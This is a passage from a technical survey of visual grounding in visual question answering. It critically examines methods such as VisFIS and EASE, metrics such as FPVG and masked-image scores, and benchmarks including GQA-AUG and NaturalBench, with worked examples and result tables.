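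The smaller gain on the large GQA split fits Ying and colleagues' finding that highlights help less when training data are plentiful. The loss with LXMERT is more worrying, and in-distribution accuracy also fell, from 67.8% to 64.2%. Reich and Schultz used a much smaller version of LXMERT, which they pretrained only on GQA, and kept the original paper's VisFIS settings, which came from experiments with a larger model on CLEVR-XAI. Better tuning might have avoided the loss, but the result shows that VisFIS can lower accuracy when applied to a new model and dataset without retuning.

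Of the three datasets, only VQA-HAT has highlights made by people, and the evidence for VisFIS is weakest there. The original gain was the smallest of the three, and Reich and Schultz found none. Their five VisFIS runs differed from their average by up to 2.9 points, so they could easily have missed a 2-point gain. The dataset is also small and its questions are harder, so the quality of the human highlights may not be the main problem. Accuracy on this split is also a poor measure of whether a model uses the evidence. In their follow-up work, Reich and Schultz found that UpDn answered 40.8% of VQA-HAT's out-of-distribution questions correctly, but only 11.8% correctly while properly relying on the relevant objects.

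Changing the model made a much larger difference than adding highlights. VisFIS reached 33.4% on the out-of-distribution questions of GQA-101k. On the same questions, Reich and colleagues report 36.5% for MMN, a transformer that works through a question in separate steps, and 56.4% for VLR, a symbolic system that retrieves its answer. VLR scored about the same in distribution (55.6%). These systems differ from UpDn in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it suggests that UpDn's design limits how much a better training loss can achieve.

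All these experiments rely on boxes from an object detector, and Ying and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to models that work on pixels. A model that divides the image into small patches would need a different way to hide the bananas, and some patches would contain both banana and crate.

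## How is reliance on the evidence measured?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model relies on the evidence, so researchers either hide parts of the image and record how the answer changes, or map how much each region influences the answer and compare that map with a human highlight. Both kinds of score are easy to misread.

### Three scores from masked images

Ying and colleagues evaluated their models with three scores. Each uses the highlights of the test questions and hides boxes by filling them with −1. Suppose a model answers the question about the bananas as follows:

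| Visible boxes | Top answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four | yellow | 0.80 |
| Bananas | yellow | 0.62 |
| Crate, awning and limes | green | 0.48 |
| Bananas and crate | yellow | 0.70 |
| Bananas and limes | green | 0.51 |
| Bananas, crate and awning | yellow | 0.66 |

Accuracy on the evidence region alone is 1 for this question, because the model answers correctly when it sees only the bananas. Confidence on the unimportant regions alone is the probability of the model's top answer when it sees everything except the bananas. Here it is 0.48, and lower is better. Agreement compares the answer from the bananas alone with the answers to three inputs that each add a random selection of other boxes. Two of those three answers are still "yellow", so agreement is 0.67. The reported scores are averages over all test questions.

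Agreement does not measure whether the answer is right. The uncertainty loss alone raised UpDn's agreement from 77.89% to 86.58%, even though it left the model unable to answer most CLEVR-XAI questions from the evidence region. The confidence score has a different flaw, since a model that splits its probability evenly between "yes" and "no" still scores 0.50, slightly worse than the model in the table.

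A more serious problem is that each score repeats a training loss at test time. The sufficiency loss trains accuracy on the evidence region, the uncertainty loss trains low confidence without it, and the output comparison trains agreement. The losses and the scores also use the same filler. A good score therefore shows that the trained behavior generalizes to new questions. Because none of the three scores uses a complete image, they don't show what the model relies on when given one.

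A model can also score better just by getting used to blank boxes. Training on random subsets without highlights brought UpDn close to VisFIS on the first score and slightly above it on agreement. VisFIS is clearly ahead only in confidence, which the uncertainty loss trains directly. The other six objectives that Ying and colleagues tested individually all raised confidence when the evidence was missing, from 55% to between 61% and 81%.

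Testing with a filler not used in training would partly separate these effects. If a model has learned to use the bananas, it should still answer "yellow" when random objects replace the other boxes. If it has only learned to handle rows of −1, its accuracy should fall.

### Does the answer change when it should?

Reich and colleagues proposed a measure that does include the complete image, called Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). The model answers each question three times, once with all the detected objects, once with only the relevant ones and once with only the irrelevant ones. A question counts as having good grounding if

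answer(all) = answer(relevant) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant)

Everything else counts as bad grounding, and the FPVG score is the percentage of questions with good grounding. The inequality is there to catch models that ignore the image, since they give the same answer every time and would satisfy the equality.

The rule does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so there are four categories:

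| Category | All objects | Relevant only | Irrelevant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grounding, correct | yellow | yellow | green |
| Good grounding, wrong | brown | brown | green |
| Bad grounding, correct | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Bad grounding, wrong | green | yellow | green |

A well-grounded answer can be wrong because the detector described an object badly, such as the bananas in an image. A reasonable, well-grounded answer can also be marked wrong, for example if the model answers "boy" and the dataset lists only "man".

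Reich and colleagues count a detected box as relevant if its overlap with an annotated object is more than half of the total area the two cover. They count it as irrelevant only if it covers no more than a quarter of any relevant object. Boxes that meet neither condition, such as one around the whole stall, appear in neither reduced image. With their usual detector, an average image had 91 boxes, of which 5 were relevant and 62 irrelevant.

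The evaluation covers nine models and training methods on about 114,000 GQA validation questions. MAC uses several attention steps, OSCAR+ is a transformer, and DFOL and VLR use symbolic rules. OSCAR+ uses features from a different detector, VinVL, so the last row shows UpDn with the same features.

| Model | Correct, all objects | Correct, relevant only | Correct, irrelevant only | Correct with good grounding | FPVG score |
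|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 15.4% | 22.6% |
| UpDn | 58.0% | 58.5% | 44.3% | 15.8% | 25.4% |
| UpDn with HINT | 58.0% | 57.9% | 43.0% | 16.3% | 26.0% |
| MCAN | 65.8% | 67.3% | 44.6% | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0% | 71.8% | 50.2% | 20.4% | 26.4% |
| MMN | 68.2% | 64.4% | 43.9% | 21.9% | 28.2% |
| DFOL | 57.5% | 57.4% | 36.7% | 20.2% | 30.2% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0% | 63.7% | 43.3% | 20.4% | 32.6% |
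| VLR | 57.4% | 61.3% | 36.0% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| UpDn with VinVL features | 64.8% | 68.3% | 43.0% | 23.9% | 33.2% |

Every model gave most of its correct answers with bad grounding (57% for VLR and 63% to 74% for the others). Accuracy does not reliably indicate grounding, since OSCAR+ had the highest accuracy, while VLR had the highest FPVG score but one of the lowest accuracies.

VisFIS raised UpDn's score by 7.1 points, while HINT raised it by 0.6. Better features raised it by 7.8 points without any highlights. However, Reich and colleagues warn that scores based on different detectors are hard to compare, because the number of relevant boxes and the set of usable questions change with the detector.

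The gain from VisFIS is also partly circular, because the equality resembles its sufficiency loss and the inequality resembles its uncertainty loss. But familiarity with masked images probably matters less here than for the three earlier scores. Without VisFIS, UpDn was as accurate with only the relevant objects as with all of them. On CLEVR-XAI, by contrast, its accuracy fell from 71% to 49% when everything except the relevant objects was filled with −1.

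### How strict is the rule?

Most failures come from the inequality. When Reich and colleagues dropped it and only required the answer to stay the same with the relevant objects, UpDn's score on in-distribution GQA-101k questions rose from 17.5% to 77.6%. So for about 60% of the questions, the model gave the same answer to all three inputs. The ranking of the models also changed, with VisFIS ahead of VLR and MMN last. Reich and colleagues reject this version partly because they think MMN and VLR should rank higher, since both have mechanisms designed for grounding. That argument is weak, because a measure is supposed to test whether such mechanisms work. Their much stronger reason is that without the inequality, the measure can't detect a model that ignores the image.

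But a well-grounded model can also give the same answer when the evidence is removed. Suppose a model relies entirely on the evidence and picks "yes" or "no" at random when the evidence is missing. It will repeat its original answer half the time, and FPVG will count each repeat as bad grounding, so the model could not get near 100% on yes/no questions. Incomplete annotations cause the same error. If the question is about the color of a soccer player's jersey and only that player is annotated, the "irrelevant" image still shows the rest of the team, and the model can get the same answer from their jerseys.

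The rule also ignores probabilities. If hiding the bananas lowers the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.30 and no other answer exceeds 0.30, the top answer hasn't changed and the grounding counts as bad. If the probability only drops from 0.41 to 0.40 but "green" overtakes "yellow", the grounding counts as good. Reich and colleagues see the use of actual answers as an advantage. They found questions for which the top answer changed although its probability fell by less than one percentage point, and a measure based on that probability alone would have missed the change. Using both answers and probabilities would be safer than using either alone.

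Two checks support FPVG despite these problems. In one, Reich and colleagues ranked the boxes by their importance to UpDn and, for a question with N relevant objects, measured the percentage of those objects in the top N. With attention as the importance score, the average was 60.9% for questions with good grounding and 26.6% for the rest. Leave-one-out scores gave 29.8% and 16.0%, and GradCAM, a gradient method, gave 10.4% and 8.5%. The differences are all in the expected direction, but their size depends heavily on the explanation method.

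The other check on FPVG uses a test that makes guessing much harder. Reich and Schultz took GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and altered the object's features so that the right answer became "dog" or another animal. UpDn answered 16.3% of these questions correctly, 12.6% with good grounding and 3.7% with bad grounding. On four earlier out-of-distribution tests, UpDn and LXMERT had answered between 28% and 40% of questions correctly with bad grounding. When the object itself is the only good clue, a sound measure should find few correct answers with bad grounding, as FPVG did here.

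### Comparing two maps

To compare a model's map with a human one, Das and colleagues and Ying and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the n regions in each map and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a region's two ranks. At the fruit stall, people rank the bananas first, then the crate, the awning and the limes. Suppose the model's scores put the crate first, then the awning, the bananas and the limes. The differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so Σ d² is 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. VQA-HAT has three human maps for each validation question, and Qiao and colleagues describe the reported score as a mean over these maps.

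The example also shows a weakness of rank correlation. The model ranks the bananas third, but its correlation is still positive because it agrees with people about the less important boxes. When only two or three of the 36 boxes matter, most of the correlation depends on the order of the irrelevant ones.

Rank correlation also depends on the method that produces the model's map, so Ying and colleagues tested how faithful each method is. As before, Sufficiency is how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the top-ranked boxes, and Comprehensiveness is how much it loses when those boxes are hidden. The table gives both in percentage points for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, with each method explaining the predicted answer.

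| Explanation method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing one box at a time | −5.2 | 22.4 |
| Leave-one-out | −5.0 | 14.3 |
| Attention | 1.2 | 20.5 |
| Plain gradient | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| SHAP | 17.1 | 2.9 |

A negative Sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the top boxes alone than with the whole image. SHAP did surprisingly badly, even with 1,000 samples per explanation. If a SHAP map of this model looks nothing like the human highlight, the map is probably poor, and the mismatch doesn't show that the model used the wrong region. The two best methods on Sufficiency both hide boxes with the same filler as the test, which may give them an advantage, though SHAP does this too and came last.

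The choice of method is less clear for photographs. On VQA-HAT, the one-box method had a Sufficiency of −3.5 with a margin of 7.3 points, which is too wide to distinguish it from most of the other methods.

### When does a plausible map go with a right answer?

Ying and colleagues analyzed faithfulness and plausibility together in 4 million predictions that UpDn models made on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution test questions of CLEVR-XAI. They sorted the predictions into three groups by the faithfulness of their explanations. For example, the best group by Sufficiency contains predictions whose confidence falls by less than one point when the model sees only the top boxes, and the worst contains those whose confidence falls by 25 points or more. Within each group, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer at each level of plausibility.

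For the most faithful explanations, accuracy rises from about 12.5% at the lowest plausibility to about 90% at the highest. For unfaithful ones, accuracy barely changes with plausibility. The trend was similar for LXMERT and on the other two datasets, though weaker in some cases.

This helps explain why comparing whole models by their plausibility is uninformative. Across the CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19, so it may well be zero. In models with low average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible explanations were in the worst group for faithfulness. These explanations looked wrong because they described the model badly, and the model's answers were often right anyway. In models with middling plausibility, only 2% of the least plausible explanations were in that group and 85% were in the best. These explanations mostly did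 show that the model relied on the wrong boxes.

Ying and colleagues suggest that highlights improve accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible. The analysis fits this view but is correlational, as they acknowledge. An easy question about one large, clearly visible object could produce both a right answer and a map that matches the highlight. The 12.5% and 90% figures also come from the ends of fitted curves, where there may be few predictions.

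Both faithfulness measures also depend on the model's initial confidence. The best group by Comprehensiveness requires a drop of at least 40 points, so it excludes every prediction with a confidence below 40%. Sufficiency has the opposite bias, since a prediction that starts at 5% can drop by at most five points and so can never be in the worst group. Confidence is related to accuracy, so the groups differ in more than faithfulness. Repeating the analysis among predictions of similar confidence and question type would be a better test.

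### Attention on the evidence, wrong answer

In current VLMs, an attention map can match the evidence even when the answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with VisualCoT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the evidence for each question. A VLM divides the image into patches, and each layer distributes attention over the patches and the words. For each layer, the study compared attention on the evidence patches with attention on the rest of the image, separately for right and wrong answers.

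The early layers attended mostly to the text. The deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. In some of these cases the model refused to answer although the evidence was present, and in others it gave only part of the answer or named something that was not there.

Liu and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well attention locates the evidence. AUROC is the probability that a random evidence patch gets more attention than a random patch from elsewhere, so chance is 50%. They computed it for every layer on 100 questions and selected the best tenth of the layers.

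| Model | Average of all layers | Average of selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 84.0% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 80.1% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 73.1% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 65.4% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 69.0% | 84.7% |

The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the same 100 questions were used to select the layers. In the main tests on four datasets, which cover text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics, maps from the selected layers averaged between 79% and 85%. These averages combine right and wrong answers, so they show that attention usually falls on the evidence, but not how much less accurate it is when the model answers incorrectly.

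Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Attention alone can't establish this, because a model may attend to the total on a receipt and still misread a digit, which would be a failure of perception. Text also stands out in a photograph, so it might draw some attention whatever the question is. Asking a different question about the same image would show how much of the attention depends on the question.

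They also tried to make the models use what they attend to. Before the model answers, their method smooths the attention map and darkens the image outside the attended regions, down to half the original brightness. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose for all eight VLMs, by 3.6 to 11.1 points and by 5.7 on average. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters rose from 73.4% to 78.4%.

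This fits the idea that the models had useful information but didn't use it. However, the maps for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models came from Qwen2.5-VL, because extracting their own attention took too much memory. The largest gain, 11.1 points for the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, therefore doesn't show what that model itself had attended to. The four models that used their own maps gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

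The method also changes the prompt, telling the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. This change alone could help on questions whose answers are printed in the image. A more general instruction to focus on the evidence changed the results by less than a point, but that instruction did not restrict the model to words from the picture. Using the new prompt with maps from other images would show how much of the gain depends on highlighting the right place.

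## Do models that use the evidence answer better on new data?

Training on highlights rests on the assumption that a model that answers for the right reasons will still answer well when the data change. A model that reads the color from the bananas should still answer correctly when shown a market where most bananas are green, while one that has learned to say "yellow" will not. Researchers can't test a model on every kind of image it may receive, but if scores for evidence use on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data, they could use those scores to choose models without having the new data.

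### Predicting out-of-distribution accuracy

Ying and colleagues tested this on about 100 UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI. On in-distribution questions, they measured each model's accuracy and average confidence, the three scores from masked images, and the plausibility and faithfulness of its explanations. They then checked how closely these measurements tracked the model's out-of-distribution accuracy.

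They also fitted a statistical model that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from several measurements together. Adding even useless inputs can make such a fit look better, so they used cross-validation. They fitted the statistical model to 90 randomly chosen VQA models, predicted the accuracy of the other 10, and computed the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times with new random splits and averaged the results. For GQA, VQA-HAT and LXMERT, they had 45 models each, which differed in training objective and random seed, and used 40 for fitting and 5 for testing.

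The table gives the average correlations on the models left out of the fit.

| In-distribution measurements | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, GQA-101k | UpDn, VQA-HAT | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with only the evidence visible | 0.333 | 0.584 | 0.627 | 0.553 |
| Agreement when unimportant boxes are added | 0.157 | 0.526 | 0.148 | 0.160 |
| Confidence with the evidence hidden | 0.021 | 0.459 | 0.530 | 0.024 |
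| Ordinary accuracy | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.850 | 0.898 |
| Ordinary accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 | 0.876 | 0.866 | 0.858 |
| Ordinary accuracy and explanation scores | 0.861 | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Ordinary accuracy and the three masked-image scores | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.859 |
| Everything | 0.891 | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.768 |

On CLEVR-XAI, ordinary accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy, so it accounts for about 74% of the variation. The best masked-image score accounts for about 11%. Adding all three scores to ordinary accuracy lowers the correlation to 0.852. On the 90 models used for fitting, the same addition raises the correlation from 0.870 to 0.874, so the fit probably picked up noise.

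Average confidence was the only useful addition on CLEVR-XAI. It also helped a little for UpDn on the other two datasets, but it made the predictions for LXMERT worse. Ying and colleagues describe the additional results as similar to the main one, but GQA is a partial exception because the masked-image scores raised the correlation there from 0.859 to 0.875, about as much as confidence did.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues report error margins of a few thousandths for CLEVR-XAI, but these reflect only how precisely 10,000 resamplings estimate an average. If the 100 models were an independent sample, a correlation of 0.863 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.91. The results from groups of five models are even less reliable. On VQA-HAT, accuracy with only the evidence visible has a correlation of 0.393 in the groups of 40 and 0.627 in the groups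 of five, which is the opposite of the pattern overfitting would have produced.

### What the correlations can show

The study shows that masked-image scores are almost no help in choosing between such models when their ordinary accuracy is already known. Using the evidence may still be useful. If better use of the evidence makes a model more accurate on both familiar and new questions, ordinary accuracy already reflects the improvement, and a separate score for evidence use adds little. This is a realistic possibility, since VisFIS raised both kinds of accuracy on all three datasets.

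The choice of models also puts the scores at a disadvantage as predictors of accuracy, because some of the training objectives raise a score directly. For example, training UpDn with the output comparison produced slightly higher agreement than training it with VisFIS, but much lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Agreement might predict accuracy better among models not trained to increase it.

Finally, each correlation covers variants of a single architecture. On CLEVR-XAI, the objectives that Ying and colleagues tested separately and in combination gave UpDn average in-distribution accuracies in a narrow range, from 71.2% to 72.8%. A correlation found within that range may not hold for a model of a different design.

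In Reich and colleagues' results on GQA-101k, the symbolic retrieval system VLR did better out of distribution than its in-distribution accuracy would predict. A straight line through the results for UpDn with and without VisFIS predicts an out-of-distribution accuracy of about 37% for VLR, but it reached 56.4%. VLR also had the highest share of in-distribution questions with good grounding under FPVG, at 37.6% compared with 25.1% for VisFIS. But grounding alone would not have ranked the models correctly either, because MMN had good grounding on only 18.7% of questions and still beat VisFIS out of distribution by 3 points.

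### When does a right answer require the evidence?

In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz offer another explanation for the weak relationship between grounding and accuracy, which is that the usual tests do not require grounding. They begin by describing a test without shortcuts. On such a test,

correct answer → correct reasoning and correct grounding

A model needs both grounding, which means relying on the relevant part of the image, and reasoning, which means drawing the right conclusion from it. Asked what color the bananas are, one model may rely on the bananas but misjudge their color. Another may be excellent at identifying colors but identify the color of the awning instead. If the awning is also yellow, the second model still answers correctly, and its mistake goes undetected.

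Better grounding does not necessarily raise accuracy, since the model may still reason incorrectly from the evidence, and accuracy can rise without better grounding if the test allows shortcuts.

Reich and Schultz use the rule to check the tests. If a test excludes shortcuts, almost no correct answers should have bad grounding under FPVG. They also derive that accuracy should equal the share of questions answered correctly with good grounding, and should not exceed the total share of questions with good grounding. Both of these conditions follow arithmetically from the first, so only the first needs to be checked.

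The table shows out-of-distribution results, averaged over five training runs. GQA-CP-large and the VQA-HAT split follow Ying and colleagues' splitting procedure. Percentages in the last column are shares of the questions that remain after excluding yes/no and other easily guessed ones.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Correct with good grounding | Correct with bad grounding | Correct with bad grounding, open questions |
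|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large, UpDn | 44.6% | 14.9% | 29.7% | 18.8% |
| GQA-CP-large, LXMERT | 53.5% | 17.3% | 36.2% | 23.2% |
| GQA-OOD, UpDn | 43.7% | 15.8% | 27.9% | 16.0% |
| GQA-OOD, LXMERT | 47.1% | 16.1% | 31.0% | 17.7% |
| VQA-CP v2, UpDn | 41.5% | 14.2% | 36.2% | 33.6% |
| VQA-CP v2, LXMERT | 42.2% | 11.3% | 39.8% | 38.6% |
| VQA-HAT split, UpDn | 40.8% | 11.8% | 33.9% | 22.1% |

All four tests clearly fail the check, but they remove some shortcuts, since the share of correct answers with bad grounding was higher on the matching in-distribution questions, at 42% to 50%.

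Part of the failure comes from FPVG's strictness on yes/no questions, so the last column is a fairer estimate. The VQA rows are also inflated, because the grounding analysis counts an answer as correct if at least one of ten annotators gave it, while ordinary accuracy gives such answers only partial credit. The two middle columns therefore add up to more than the accuracy in those rows. On the open GQA questions, which avoid both problems, slightly more than half of the correct answers still had bad grounding.

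### Changing the object but not the question

Reich and Schultz built the GQA-AUG test by changing the object that answers each question and keeping the wording the same, so shortcuts should fail on it. They started from 16,000 GQA validation questions and gave each one up to ten new answers from the same category, producing 156,000 new questions. They didn't need to edit photographs because the input describes each object by word vectors. On average, they changed 4.2 objects per question.

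They tested five models trained on ordinary GQA questions. They also retrained four of these models on inputs whose relevant objects they had corrected with the repair method from their earlier paper. This retraining used no highlight loss, and they did not repair the test inputs for the original questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Good grounding, original questions | Accuracy, altered questions | Correct with bad grounding, altered questions |
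|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1% | 34.0% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| LXMERT | 42.0% | 30.8% | 13.8% | 4.8% |
| MMN | 43.1% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 4.1% |
| MAC | 40.4% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 6.0% |
| VLR | 39.1% | 47.2% | 81.2% | 4.0% |
| UpDn, repaired training | 41.7% | 42.9% | 64.4% | 2.9% |
| LXMERT, repaired training | 42.2% | 41.4% | 58.7% | 4.2% |
| MMN, repaired training | 43.8% | 43.7% | 59.9% | 4.3% |
| MAC, repaired training | 40.8% | 42.8% | 63.9% | 2.9% |

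Repairing the training inputs raised UpDn's accuracy by 1.6 points on the original questions and by 48 points on the altered ones. Ordinary accuracy would have made the two versions look nearly equal, but their grounding scores on the original questions differed more, at 34.0% and 42.9%.

This pattern is the opposite of the one on CLEVR-XAI. Across the nine rows, accuracy on the altered questions correlates at −0.11 with accuracy on the original questions and at 0.92 with good grounding on the original questions. Without VLR, the correlations are 0.30 and 0.89. But nine rows are very few, and the eight trained models fall into two clusters according to whether their training inputs were repaired, so anything else the repair changed would correlate with the result in the same way.

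GQA-AUG is also unusually favorable to grounding. The altered input contains the answer as a word vector, so a model only has to find the right object and return its name. This suits VLR, which retrieves its answers. VLR's accuracy more than doubled on the altered questions, probably because the new names have no detector errors. The same research group designed the test, the grounding measure, the repair method and VLR, so an independent test would be valuable.

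### Comparing models and comparing questions

The two papers measure different things, and their results are compatible. If many correct answers on a split do not need the evidence, a model's use of the evidence will be a poor predictor of its accuracy there. Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend the masked-image scores as measures of generalization. Reich and Schultz conclude that accuracy on the usual splits is not a reliable sign of grounding. The results on GQA-AUG support Reich and Schultz's explanation, but only for questions about object names. Neither team ran a correlation study with 100 models on a test like GQA-AUG.

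Results for individual questions are consistent with both papers. Reich and colleagues grouped the GQA-101k questions by FPVG and counted right and wrong answers in each group. The table shows their ratios converted to accuracies.

| Model | Good grounding, in distribution | Bad grounding, in distribution | Good grounding, out of distribution | Bad grounding, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
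| UpDn | 57% | 53% | 44% | 30% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 58% | 55% | 46% | 32% |
| MMN | 66% | 53% | 55% | 36% |
| VLR | 66% | 52% | 68% | 51% |

UpDn's well-grounded answers were more accurate than its other answers by about 5 points in distribution and 13 points out of distribution. The assumption behind highlight training predicts this gap, which appeared on a dataset where the masked-image scores added little to ordinary accuracy. The comparison is correlational, though, and easy questions could account for some of the difference.

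VisFIS raised the share of well-grounded answers out of distribution from 19.3% to 25.2%. If well-grounded and badly grounded answers had each stayed as accurate as they were with UpDn, that increase would have added only about 0.8 points to overall accuracy. The actual gain was about 2.6 points, so most of it came from higher accuracy within both groups. Better grounding may have contributed in ways that a yes-or-no measure misses, but these figures do not show that VisFIS helps mainly by turning badly grounded answers into well-grounded ones.

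### What does each test change?

Whether a test can show that using the evidence helps depends on how the test data differ from the training data. VQA-CP changes which answers go with each question opening, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* showed that a model can therefore score higher just by reversing the answer preferences it learned in training. The splits of Ying and colleagues mainly change how common each question type is, although Reich and Schultz describe them as changing the answer frequencies within each type.

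Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, introduced GQA-OOD to avoid some of the problems with VQA-CP. Models train on the ordinary GQA training set, and the test separates common answers from rare ones. The method groups questions by type and subject, for example all questions about the color of bananas. Suppose such a group has 70 questions with the answer "yellow", 20 with "green" and 10 with "brown". The method first checks that the answers are uneven enough, using their entropy divided by its maximum:

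0.80 / ln 3 = 0.73

The group qualifies because this is below 0.9. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. The average here is 33.3 occurrences, which makes the limit 40, so "green" and "brown" are both rare.

Because common and rare answers come from the same groups, researchers can test one trained model on both. GQA-OOD also has a validation set with the same kind of shift, so they don't need to tune on the test questions. Answer habits do affect accuracy on its rare answers. When Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on the full GQA question set instead of the balanced one, ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 60.7% to 59.8%. Accuracy on rare answers, under a stricter definition of rare, fell by 4.3 points, from 33.8% to 29.5%. But the results of Reich and Schultz suggest that a model can still get a rare answer right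 from the wrong region.

Such splits are harder to construct for current VLMs, whose training data are very large and often secret. *NaturalBench* (2024) uses pairs instead, as VQA v2 did. Each item has two similar images and two questions whose answers differ between the images. The researchers chose image pairs whose captions had confused CLIP, a model that matches images to text. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions, and two people checked every answer. GPT-3.5, which received no images, did no better than chance, even after fine-tuning on half of the English items.

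| *NaturalBench* | Single answers correct | Question correct for both images | All four answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so these scores do not describe today's best systems. The gap between the columns is still informative, because the models often gave the same answer to both images. When the researchers adjusted the decision threshold so that GPT-4o had to give different answers, its score for getting both images right rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. This adjustment makes the task easier, because random guessing would succeed half the time instead of a quarter. Even so, GPT-4o evidently responded to the difference between the images in many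 cases where its ordinary answers did not change.

*NaturalBench* shows whether a model uses the image, but not whether it uses the right part. Two photographs that differ in the color of a jacket may also differ in the background, so a model that associates the background with the answer can answer correctly for both.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What can succeed without the right region |
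|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | source of the images | answers that go with each question opening | reversing learned answer frequencies |
| Splits of Ying and colleagues | source of the images | mainly how common each question type is | learned answers, where they still hold |
| GQA-OOD | training set and question groups | common or rare answers | clues from other objects |
| NaturalBench | the question | the whole image and the answer | differences in the background |
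| GQA-AUG | the question and most other objects | the relevant objects and the answer | very little, for questions about object names |

Of these tests, GQA-AUG is best able to reveal a benefit of using the evidence, because the relevant object supports a new answer while its surroundings still suggest the old one. However, it would not detect a model that reads the altered object correctly but also changes its answer when something irrelevant changes. Detecting that failure requires swaps like those Gupta and colleagues use in SwapMix. Both tests currently depend on lists of objects, so applying them to a VLM would mean editing the photograph itself without leaving traces that reveal where the edit was made.

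## Do highlights help current vision-language models, and which kind?

Current VLMs turn patches of the image into visual tokens and process them together with the words of the question, without the lists of boxes and answers that UpDn and LXMERT rely on. Min, Valkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foveated Reasoning* that the number of tokens grows with the area of the image, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling an image's width and height therefore multiplies the computation for attention by about 16.

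The VLM writes its response one token at a time:

π(y | p) = Π_t π(y_t | p, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here p is the image and question together, y is the response, and y_t is its t-th token. Each token can depend on the ones before it, so if the model has already written "the bananas look ripe", it may infer "yellow" from that sentence and make little further use of the image.

These differences make highlights harder to apply. Researchers have to turn each highlight into a target for many patches and choose which layer and which words of the response the target applies to.

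Hu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on final answers can't distinguish correct answers based on evidence from lucky guesses. It also doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from looking at the wrong region or from reasoning badly about the right one.

### Pulling attention toward the evidence

Hu and colleagues' method, EASE (Evidence-Anchored Spatial Attention), is a modern version of the attention losses that researchers tried on UpDn. It turns each evidence box into a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting centered on the box. The standard deviations are a quarter of the box's width and height, so the edges of the box are two standard deviations from the center. EASE computes the Gaussian at every visual token and scales the values to sum to 1. If a question has several boxes, it averages their Gaussians, which gives a small box as much total weight as a large one. It then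 mixes in a uniform distribution U over all the visual tokens:

P_target = 0.9 · P_evid + 0.1 · U

The model's side of the comparison is the attention from its response tokens to the image in one layer, two thirds of the way through the network. EASE averages this attention over the layer's attention heads and rescales it to sum to 1 over the visual tokens. The full loss is

L = L_RL + λ · average of KL(P_model, P_target)

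where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and λ is 0.001. The average covers up to 64 tokens from each response that earned the reward. Wrong responses add nothing to the attention term, because Hu and colleagues consider their attention an unreliable guide.

Suppose the image of the fruit stall has 100 visual tokens, ten of them on the bananas, and treat the Gaussian as flat over those ten. The target then puts 91% of the attention on the bananas and 9% on everything else. If the model puts only 40% on the bananas, spread evenly, the KL term is

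0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.91) + 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.09) = −0.33 + 1.14 = 0.81 nats

The loss term is zero when the model's attention matches the target. Because of the rescaling, it controls where attention falls within the image but not how much attention goes to the image instead of the text. The term could therefore still be zero for a model that writes "yellow" based almost entirely on its own earlier words.

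Hu and colleagues compared EASE with GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that served as their main baseline. All three methods used the same questions. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks covering fine visual detail, hallucination, mathematics and logic.

| Model | Original | GRPO | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 61.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 68.1 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
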